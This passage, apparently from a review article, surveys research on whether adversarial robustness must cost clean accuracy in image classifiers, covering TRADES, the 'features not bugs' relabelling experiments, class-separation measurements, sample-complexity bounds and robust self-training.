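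Here $x'$ ranges over the permitted variants of $x$. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes any difference between the network's output on an image and its output on the worst variant of that image, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The second term doesn't use the label, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method trains the network to give altered images the correct label. The weight β (written $1/\lambda$ in the paper) controls how strongly training favors robustness over accuracy. In the striped example, a weight near zero leads to the accurate classifier and a very large one leads to the constant answer.

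These results are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, so the robust accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the task being easier.

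A larger network trained with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, better on both than Mądry and colleagues' network, which got 87.30% and 47.04% under a similar attack. So at least part of the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues lost was due to their method rather than the data. Raising β to 6 increased the larger network's robust accuracy to 56.61% but reduced its clean accuracy to 84.92%. TRADES also won the robust-model track of a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, and its adjustable weight later influenced how researchers designed and reported defences.

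### Accurate networks that were easier to fool

Tsipras and colleagues cited supporting evidence from networks that nobody had trained to be robust. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 well-known ImageNet classifiers and measured how large a change it took to make each one give a randomly chosen wrong label. AlexNet, a 2012 network with 56.9% accuracy, needed the largest changes. NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%, needed the smallest. For six of the networks they fitted a curve:

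$$\text{change needed} = \big[\,2.9 \ln(\text{error rate}) + 6.2\,\big] \times 10^{-2}$$

According to this curve, halving the error rate reduces the change needed to fool a network by about 0.02, which is more than half the change needed to fool AlexNet. The trend also held on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. Su and colleagues suggested that a more accurate network has to be more sensitive to fine differences, such as those between dog breeds, and that an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

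The formula makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The six networks were those that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. In any group chosen that way, higher accuracy must come with lower robustness, since otherwise one member would beat another on both. Beyond these six, the pattern is loose. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy, close to AlexNet's, was among the easiest to fool. Within several families of networks, the deeper versions were slightly more robust to changes capped per colour value, and the deeper ResNets were also more accurate. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture mattered more than size. The attacks also succeeded almost every time on all 18 networks, so the comparison is among networks that were all fragile.

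### Whether photographs follow such a distribution

Theorem 2.1 proves that some datasets force a choice between accuracy and robustness, but it does not show that datasets of photographs do. Tsipras and colleagues wrote only that the two goals "might be fundamentally at odds". Recent restatements keep the qualification. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, introduces the result with "there are distributions where", and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) limits it to "certain data distributions". *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) notes that work in this area commonly assumes a "curated data distribution".

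The conflict also arises outside their recipe. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best robust classifiers for classes whose data follow bell curves and found tradeoffs that grow when one class is more common than another. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) reports that for two equally common classes of this type, the conflict disappears only under a symmetry "unimaginable to hold in practice". In October 2026, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* extended the pattern to a simplified version of the networks behind language models. It proved that, except in a special case, adversarial training on such data lowers clean accuracy even with unlimited examples.

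So some conflict may well be normal, but these theorems don't establish how large it is on photographs. In Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, its size depends on an assumed value, $p$, which is the robust classifier's clean accuracy. That classifier can lose at most $1-p$, which is 5 points when $p$ is 0.95 and 0.1 points when $p$ is 0.999. Adding robust features would also shrink the loss. With three independent features that are each right 95% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.3% of the time, and an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can't change the vote. Applying the argument to CIFAR-10 would require knowing how well robust patterns alone can predict the label, which can't be derived from the theorem.

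In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that, for sufficiently flexible classifiers and smoothly varying data, the best robust decision boundary lies within a distance proportional to ε of the most accurate one, or to √ε if that boundary has corners. A small perturbation budget should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly. They contrast this with Tsipras and colleagues' result, which they describe as being about linear classifiers, but Tsipras and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 holds for any classifier. The two results are compatible because Tsipras and colleagues' invented dataset breaks the smoothness condition (its strong feature jumps between −1 and +1), and because the constant of proportionality depends on the data. The 2026 guarantee also limits how far the boundary moves, not how much accuracy is lost,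 and the loss could still be large if many images lie near the boundary. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) adds that equally robust classifiers can differ in clean accuracy, so choosing carefully among them might recover some of the loss.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, objected to the definition of an error. The usual definition assumes that a permitted change never alters the correct label. In the striped example that is plainly false, because a shift of ε can carry a point into a stripe where the other label is correct, and the constant classifier gets credit for ignoring this. Suggala and colleagues called the resulting tradeoff an "illusion". They proposed to count a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, would give the same answer before and after it. If the reference is also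 the most accurate classifier possible, the tradeoff vanishes. (This is partly true by construction, since no change can count as fooling the reference itself.)

The objection also applies to the dataset with 10,000 weak features. After the attack, the opposite label is the best guess for almost every input. The attacked classifier has made a mistake if the label is assigned by a person who uses the strong feature. But if the weak features are part of what the label means, the attacker has changed the input's class.

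Suggala and colleagues also worked out when the usual definition gives a tradeoff. There is no tradeoff if at least one of the most accurate classifiers keeps the same prediction within ε of every input that can occur. Otherwise, putting enough weight on robustness must reduce clean accuracy. In their example, two squares of points are separated by a gap of width 2, and adversarial training loses no accuracy for ε up to 1 but can lose some beyond that. For CIFAR-10, they cited a user study suggesting that no such classifier exists at ε = 0.1, about three times the usual value. They left open whether one exists at the usual ε, though later measurements suggest that image classes are well separated at that scale.

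People seem to be a counterexample to any forced choice, since they recognise objects accurately and don't notice these perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They also replied that even if a classifier that is both robust and perfectly accurate exists for a benchmark, current networks may still get their accuracy from non-robust features, and would lose some of it when adversarial training stopped them from using those features. The second reply weakens the original claim considerably, because it places the conflict in how current networks learn rather than in the data. It also depends on real images containing non-robust features that predict the label. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues had examined this directly only in linear classifiers of handwritten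 digits.

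## The view that adversarial perturbations contain predictive features

In their second reply, Tsipras and colleagues assumed that real photographs contain non-robust features that predict the label. If so, the faint noise that makes a network classify a dog as a cat contains something that photographs of cats also contain, though people don't notice it. A year later, several of the same researchers tested this directly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They built altered training sets, trained ordinary networks on them and measured accuracy on untouched test photographs. In one of these sets, every label looked wrong to a person, but the network trained on it still classified ordinary photographs far more accurately than chance.

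### Useful features and robust ones

The definitions are for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the data, which makes features in different units comparable. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label at least this much on average:

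$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees with the label after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes, and inf means the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but doesn't meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$. The attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero, so that it predicts the wrong class.

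In Tsipras and colleagues' invented dataset, the strong feature has an average agreement of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and an attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower it only to 0.84. Each weak feature has an agreement of 0.03, which the same attacker can lower to −0.03. With a budget of 0.01, the weak features would count as robust, because the definition of a robust feature depends on what the attacker is allowed to do.

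A classifier in this framework adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. (In a deep network, the features are the values in the last layer before the output.) The simplest training loss, when the two classes are equally common, is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] \;=\; -\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]$$

The right-hand side depends on each feature only through its usefulness, not through what an attacker could do to it, so ordinary training does not favor ears and tails over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well. Adversarial training does discourage models from relying on fragile features, as it did in Tsipras and colleagues' dataset.

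### Filtering photographs through a robust network

If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, then ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Nobody knows how to delete these features from a photograph by hand, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

Suppose the training image $x$ is a frog. They recorded $g(x)$, the values in the robust network's last layer before the output. They then picked another training image at random, perhaps a truck, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the network's internal values for it were close to those for the frog:

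$$\min_{x_r} \big\| g(x_r) - g(x) \big\|_2$$

The result $x_r$ went into the new training set with the label "frog". The procedure copies the features that the robust network uses. Whatever else is in the picture comes from the truck, and because the starting picture was chosen without regard to the label, those leftovers shouldn't help to predict it. (This assumes that the descent leaves the other features alone, which they had no way to guarantee.)

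As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, with attacks limited in $\ell_2$ norm.

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
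| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images from robust filter | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images from ordinary filter | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data thus raised the robust accuracy of ordinary training from about 4% to 48% at the smaller budget. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps, or switching to another attack loss, lowered the figure by no more than 2 points. Networks with a different architecture from the filter gave the same results, so the new images didn't just encode the first network's parameters. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) add in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that this dataset is a counterexample to any claim that some standard ingredient, such as the architecture or the optimiser, makes networks fragile whatever data they learn from.

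However, the filtered data recovered only part of the robustness. At the smaller budget, the network had 77% robust accuracy on its filtered training images, 62% on filtered test images and 48% on ordinary test images. So some of the loss comes from imperfect generalization and some from the difference between filtered and ordinary images.

Accuracy has been lower in tests with the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on a network trained on such a set and measured 12.37% accuracy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. When they then used their trained network as the filter, it produced pictures that looked like those from an ordinary network. They concluded that the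 network had gone back to using non-robust features.

One explanation is that the two kinds of feature are hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some non-robust features respond to small parts of visible ones, such as a cat's whiskers. A filtered picture of the whole cat still contains those parts, so an ordinary network may learn them. The filtering experiment is good evidence that the data affect how robust a network becomes, but it didn't produce a dataset free of non-robust features.

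### Learning from labels that look wrong

The pictures in the control set mostly resembled the random images they started from, so a person would call the labels wrong. Networks trained on the set still had 87.68% clean accuracy. However, the filtering procedure could change a picture by much more than an attacker may. Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter version in which the only link between picture and label was a small adversarial perturbation.

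They took each training image $x$ with its label $y$, chose a target class $t$, and used 100 steps of PGD to find the small change that best made a standard network answer $t$:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

They then replaced the altered image's original label with $t$. A photograph of a dog, perturbed towards "cat", became a training example of a cat. The perturbations had an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

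In one version they drew $t$ at random for each image. In the other, $t$ depended on the true class by a fixed rule, which moved every class one place along the list. On CIFAR-10 that means every picture labelled "cat" showed a bird, and every picture of a cat had the label "deer". New networks, trained in the ordinary way on these sets, had the following accuracy on untouched test images with their true labels:

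| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. These networks learned a good deal about real photographs even though none of their training images had visible content that was deliberately matched to its label.

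In the random version, robust features can leak into the training data, as Engstrom and colleagues explain with a toy example. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels are initially uncorrelated with the feature, but the attack pushes it towards whichever label the image receives, so their average agreement rises from 0 to 0.1. A network could learn the robust feature from this weak correlation. Gabriel Goh of OpenAI estimated that such leakage contributes a little to the random result, and found no evidence that it affects the fixed-rule one.

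With the fixed rule, leakage lowers accuracy on real photographs. If every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", the feature starts with an agreement of −1, and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. Visible features therefore predict the training labels very well but predict the wrong class on real photographs. A network that learned them would call a real cat a deer. To call it a cat, the network must have learned the features in the perturbation, even though the visible features were an easy alternative throughout training. The 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule is therefore stronger evidence that perturbations contain predictive features than the 63.3% is.

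Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the network relied on the visible features. It predicted the next class in the list, such as "deer" for a cat, on 16.2% of test images, much less often than it predicted the true class. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with the true class predicted on 5.8% of images and the next class on 65.5%. Perturbations of that size can't change much that a robust network uses, so only the visible content was left to learn from. The reversal is a useful control because it shows that the method could have given the opposite answer.

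The networks did about as well on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set with a somewhat different mix of photographs, scoring 55% after random relabelling and 44% after the fixed rule. Independent researchers have repeated the experiment. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, reproduced the fixed-rule result from scratch. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% after random relabelling and 33.4% after the fixed rule.

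### What the relabelled pictures rule out

At least some of what standard attacks change must help to classify ordinary images, because the defect view can't explain the accuracies in the table. On that view, a network has put a large weight on a quirk that has nothing to do with real cats. An attacker could exploit the quirk, and a second network trained on the attacked images would learn it too. But the second network would do no better than chance on real photographs, since real cats don't have the quirk.

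The result also rules out the possibility that non-robust features are useful only because they contain a robust part. The definitions allow such features. For example, a feature that adds a fur detector to a noise pattern unrelated to any label is useful because of the fur and non-robust because of the noise. If all non-robust features were like this, the attack would change only the noise. Under the fixed rule, the fur would stay paired with the wrong label, and a network trained on that set would fail on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments therefore establish something stronger than their definitions express.

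Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples come from faults in a particular network rather than from predictive features. They also accept that the data need not be the only cause, since an architecture might be unable to learn a given feature. Critics have asked whether the predictive patterns come from the photographs or from the network that computed the perturbations. These points leave a narrower claim, that correcting a network's other faults won't make it robust as long as useful non-robust features exist and ordinary training rewards their use.

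### Why one perturbation fools many networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed the transfer of attacks between networks to similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues explain the similarity by arguing that the fragile features are in the data. Networks trained on samples of the same data therefore tend to learn the same fragile features, and a perturbation that reverses those features affects all the networks that learned them.

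This implies that if a type of network learns a lot from another network's perturbations, the two must use similar fragile features, so attacks should also transfer well between them. To test this, the researchers computed perturbations on a ResNet-50, relabelled the images by the fixed rule, and trained five architectures on the result: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 itself. They also trained the five on the original data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled these networks. Architectures that were more accurate after training on the relabelled images also had higher transfer rates. Accuracies ranged from roughly 25% to 50%, and transfer rates from roughly 60% to 100%. The pattern held when the researchers counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label.

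Five points are weak evidence of a trend, and one of them is for the architecture that the perturbations came from. Perturbations designed not to transfer provide better evidence. Nakkiran constructed some that fooled one network but not others trained for the same task, and found that new networks couldn't learn to classify from them. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and got 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about what guessing would give. New networks therefore learn something about real images from perturbations that transfer and almost nothing from those that don't, as the feature account predicts.

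This view also predicts that transfer should fail between networks that rely on different features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already made this point with a thought experiment in which two models see separate parts of the input, so an attack on one leaves the other unaffected. Li and colleagues later found that attacks transferred easily between different architectures trained on labelled images, but poorly between those and networks trained on the same images without labels. The fragile features a network learns evidently depend on its training objective as well as its dataset.

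### Two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for exact mathematics. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input follows a bell curve in several dimensions:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_*,\, \Sigma_*)$$

The vector $\mu_*$ is the centre of the +1 class, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$ describes how much each feature varies. Unlike Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, the model has no feature that takes only two values. The best classifier takes the sign of $x^\top \Sigma_*^{-1}\mu_*$. When the features vary independently, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

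In an example with invented numbers, a linear classifier uses two features. The first has class centres at ±3 and a standard deviation of 3, and on its own it classifies 84% of inputs correctly. The second has centres at ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and on its own it classifies 99.9% correctly. Each feature's weight is its centre divided by its variance, which gives 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and 0.3/0.01 = 30, so an input at the centre of the +1 class scores 1 + 9 = 10. An attacker who lowers the first feature by 0.6 reduces the score to 9.8. The same change to the second feature reduces it to −8, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

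These two changes use the same amount of the attacker's budget, but 0.6 is a fifth of a standard deviation for the first feature and six standard deviations for the second. Distance measured in the data's standard deviations is called Mahalanobis distance, and the classifier's decisions depend on it. The classifier is vulnerable because a change that is small by the attacker's measure can be very large by the classifier's.

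Theorem 1 makes this exact for an attacker who pays a price $C$ for distance instead of facing a fixed limit. In $d$ dimensions, the attack raises the loss by

$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(I + (C\,\Sigma_* - I)^{-1}\big)^2\Big] - d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when all directions vary equally, because the attacker's measure and the data's then agree up to scale. With $C = 1$ and two features of variance 2, the formula gives 6. With variances of 2.8 and 1.2, which have the same total, it gives about 36, and nearly all of that comes from the direction that varies less.

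Theorem 2 describes what adversarial training learns when the budget is small enough. It finds the true class centres but replaces the true covariance with a larger one:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2}$$

The number λ falls as the budget grows, so a stronger attacker adds more of the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. In the example, training against a budget of about 0.06 makes the classifier behave as if the second feature had a variance of 0.026 instead of 0.01. Its weight falls from 30 to about 11, while the first feature's weight hardly changes. Clean accuracy drops only from 99.92% to 99.82%, but the number of errors more than doubles.

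The model also may explain why adversarial noise doesn't look like the class it pushes the classifier towards. The line between the two class centres runs mostly along the first feature, but the direction that changes the ordinary classifier's score fastest runs almost entirely along the second, at an angle of about 84 degrees to that line. By Theorem 3, robust training can bring the two directions closer in the worst case, which fits Tsipras and colleagues' observation that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. Photographs are not drawn from two bell curves, so the model shows only how the mechanism could work. The evidence that it does work in real networks comes from the relabelled pictures.

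### Robustness as a human requirement

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". The labels give each picture's class but don't specify that a network should rely on features such as ears rather than a faint texture. People add that requirement when they treat two pictures separated by a small $\ell_2$ distance as the same picture, and training only for accuracy doesn't impose it on the network.

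Training robust and interpretable models will therefore require explicitly building in "human priors", meaning assumptions about which patterns should count. Adversarial training builds in one such assumption, that small changes to pixel values don't matter, but leaves out many others that people would want. If a network relies on patterns that people can't perceive, an explanation of its decisions that uses only perceptible patterns will be easy to understand but won't accurately describe how the network made them.

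Mądry and colleagues took the set of permitted changes as given in their min–max objective. If networks fail because they use real patterns that people reject, researchers also have to specify which patterns are acceptable, and limits on pixel changes are a poor way to do that.

### Fragile features without a forced choice

These results show that non-robust features predict the label, but they do not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. Giving up non-robust features loses information about the label only if the robust features lack that information.

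Ilyas and colleagues give a two-feature example in which accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Both features predict the label, and many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. By their account, training with any standard loss leads to a boundary that uses the fragile second feature, so the classifier is accurate but easy to fool. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore that feature, which leaves it perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

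A change to Tsipras and colleagues' dataset has a similar effect. Let the strong feature match the label always, instead of 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature is then right on every input, clean or attacked. The 10,000 weak features are as useful and as fragile as before, and the simple loss above still rewards weight on them. If the overall size of the weights is fixed, that loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to the feature's usefulness, which is 1 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. The resulting classifier is right on 99.96% of clean inputs but on only about 0.4% of inputs attacked with a budget of 0.06. Here robustness would cost nothing, and training misses it anyway. (Another loss, or much longer training, might find the better classifier.)

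The experiments on photographs don't show which case applies to them. Training on the relabelled sets measures how much a network can learn from fragile features alone, not how much those features add to the robust ones. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy of 90.83% is a little more informative, since it shows that a classifier with substantial robustness can be at least that accurate on CIFAR-10. But the 4.4-point gap below ordinary training could reflect either information that only fragile features contain or robust features that the network failed to learn from 50,000 images.

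## The view that more data, larger models or better methods remove the conflict

Ilyas and colleagues' robust network lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy. If this happened because the network failed to learn some robust features, then more images, a larger network or a better method could recover the lost accuracy. People who hold this view accept that ordinary training rewards networks for using fragile features, but they deny that classifying photographs requires a choice between accuracy and robustness.

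### How far apart the image classes are

If images of different classes are never close together, an attacker who can make only small changes can't turn one into the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

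| Dataset | Closest pair, test and training image | Closest pair, both training images | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The closest pair in CIFAR-10 differs by 54 of the 255 steps in at least one value, and the usual attacker can move each value by only 8. (Yang and colleagues left out a handful of bad examples, such as pictures that appear twice in Restricted ImageNet, once as a cat and once as a dog.)

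They then proved that enough distance guarantees a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Write $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ for the set of all possible pictures of class $i$, and give each input the label of the nearest class:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

Suppose every possible cat picture is at least 54 steps from every possible dog picture, and a classifier labels each picture with the class it is closest to. After an attack of 8 steps, a cat picture is at most 8 steps from the cats and at least 46 from the dogs, so the classifier still answers "cat". In general, if classes are at least $2r$ apart, this classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against changes of up to $r$.

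The theorem does not apply to Tsipras and colleagues' dataset, where almost identical inputs can have opposite labels. This can happen because the weak features follow normal distributions, which cover all values for both classes, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. Yang and colleagues considered it more realistic to assume that classes are separated, and concluded that the tradeoff in image classification is "not intrinsic".

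The measurements don't fully support that conclusion, because they cover particular pictures and not all possible ones. A wide gap is also to be expected, since two unrelated pictures with 3,072 values each will nearly always differ a lot in at least one value. A new photograph of a cat may be as far from the training cats as from the training dogs, in which case the nearest training image is a poor guide to its label. The classifier in the proof avoids this problem only because it is defined using the positions of all possible cat images.

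Yang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary architectures can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They trained a wide network on the CIFAR-10 test images as well as the training images, and it reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. They acknowledged that training on the test images was cheating, but the result shows that neither the labels nor the size of the network forces a tradeoff on these 60,000 images, so the difficulty is with images the network hasn't seen.

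### How many examples robustness takes

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that such a network could correctly classify almost all attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of attacked test images. In Yang and colleagues' version of the experiment, robust accuracy was 93% on training images and 44% on test images.

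Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 images were too few, and they studied a dataset where they could calculate the number required. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the input has $d$ features that follow a bell curve around one of two opposite centres:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$$

They let the noise σ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, which keeps the ordinary task easy enough to learn from a single example.

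Suppose, with values invented for illustration, that there are $d = 3{,}072$ features, each with a true centre of 1 and a noise level of 4. A learner with one example can use it as a set of weights. Each weight is then 1 plus noise of size 4, and about 40% of the weights have the wrong sign. On clean inputs these errors mostly cancel, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 pushes every feature in the harmful direction, including those with useless weights. These changes add up, and robust accuracy falls to about 2%. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights to about 1.3, which is enough for more than 99% robust accuracy.

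In general, the number of examples $n$ needed for robust learning satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

for some constants $c$ and $c'$. For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary learning. Going from a CIFAR-10 image to a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would multiply the requirement by about seven.

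The lower bound holds for every learning method. With too few examples, the learner's best estimate of the centre is so small in each feature that the attacker can subtract it entirely. The two classes then look the same to a learner with only those examples, and it does no better than guessing. The limit is on learning, however, since someone who knew the true centre could build an accurate and robust classifier.

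Photographs need not follow the same formula. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose features are all exactly +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds every feature of such an input removes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed for robustness. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, with more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy, as the theory suggests.

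These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not yet why clean accuracy falls. A shortage of examples could leave a network fragile without making it less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Correct extra data that makes a model worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proposed a mechanism for the fall in accuracy in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They showed that the altered images added in adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when their labels are correct and the best possible model is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

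Their smallest example has three features, and the correct output is a weighted sum of them with true weights $(1, 0, \theta_3)$. (They treat the first two weights as variables; 1 and 0 are one choice.) The learner is trained on the input $(0, 0, 1)$, whose output determines only the third weight. It picks the smallest weights that fit, as many training methods tend to do, so it sets the first two to 0, which is correct only for the second.

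Adding the input $(1, 1, 0)$, with its correct output of 1, requires only that the first two weights add up to 1. The smallest weights with that sum are 0.5 and 0.5, so the first weight moves closer to its correct value but the second becomes wrong. If the second feature has ten times the variance of the first in the population, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

Their first theorem gives the general change in error:

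$$L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

Here $v$ is the part of the true weights that the extra data determine, $w$ is the part that remains unknown, and Σ describes how the features vary together. The first term, the benefit, is never negative. The second can be negative, and in the example it is −4.5, which outweighs the benefit of 2.75. When the combined data cover every direction, $w$ is zero, so the extra data do no harm.

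A loss of clean accuracy can come from too little data combined with a learner's preference for small weights. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier reported a loss that appeared only when there were plenty of images. Both findings would fit a loss that first grows and then shrinks as data is added, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled training images, so the claim that the loss would disappear with unlimited data is an extrapolation.

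Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training as a remedy. An ordinary network labels a large collection of unlabelled images, and a second network trains robustly on these and the original images. The labels keep the second network's predictions on clean images close to those of the ordinary network. The researchers proved that robust self-training removes the tradeoff completely for linear regression without noise. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already reported that it "mostly eliminates" the tradeoff on a synthetic curve-fitting problem.

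On CIFAR-10, with extra images from the Tiny Images collection, the method improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of labelled set. However, the real target is the clean accuracy of ordinary training. The extra images also matter a great deal. A version that Yang and colleagues ran with labelled data only reached 83.9% clean accuracy, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training.

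### Robust classifiers may have to be more complicated

More data won't help if the network can't represent a robust solution. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, turned Mądry and colleagues' drawing of dots and squares into a theorem. In the paper's setup, each of $n$ features equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. The sum of 40,000 such features averages 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000, which is more than enough to reverse its sign.

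In this setting, any classifier based on a weighted sum is vulnerable to attack, and using more features makes it both more accurate and more vulnerable. A classifier that rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them loses no accuracy under attack, so the tradeoff disappears when slightly more complicated classifiers are allowed.

Rounding takes little computation, but Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no such easy fix. One feature reveals the answer but is small enough for an attacker to erase. The remaining features also determine the answer, but calculating it from them takes exponential time. An ordinary classifier can use the first feature, whereas a robust one has to do the long calculation. Nakkiran conceded that such an extreme case is unlikely to occur in nature. He thought that a robust classifier of photographs exists, and his positive evidence was that people seem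 to be one.

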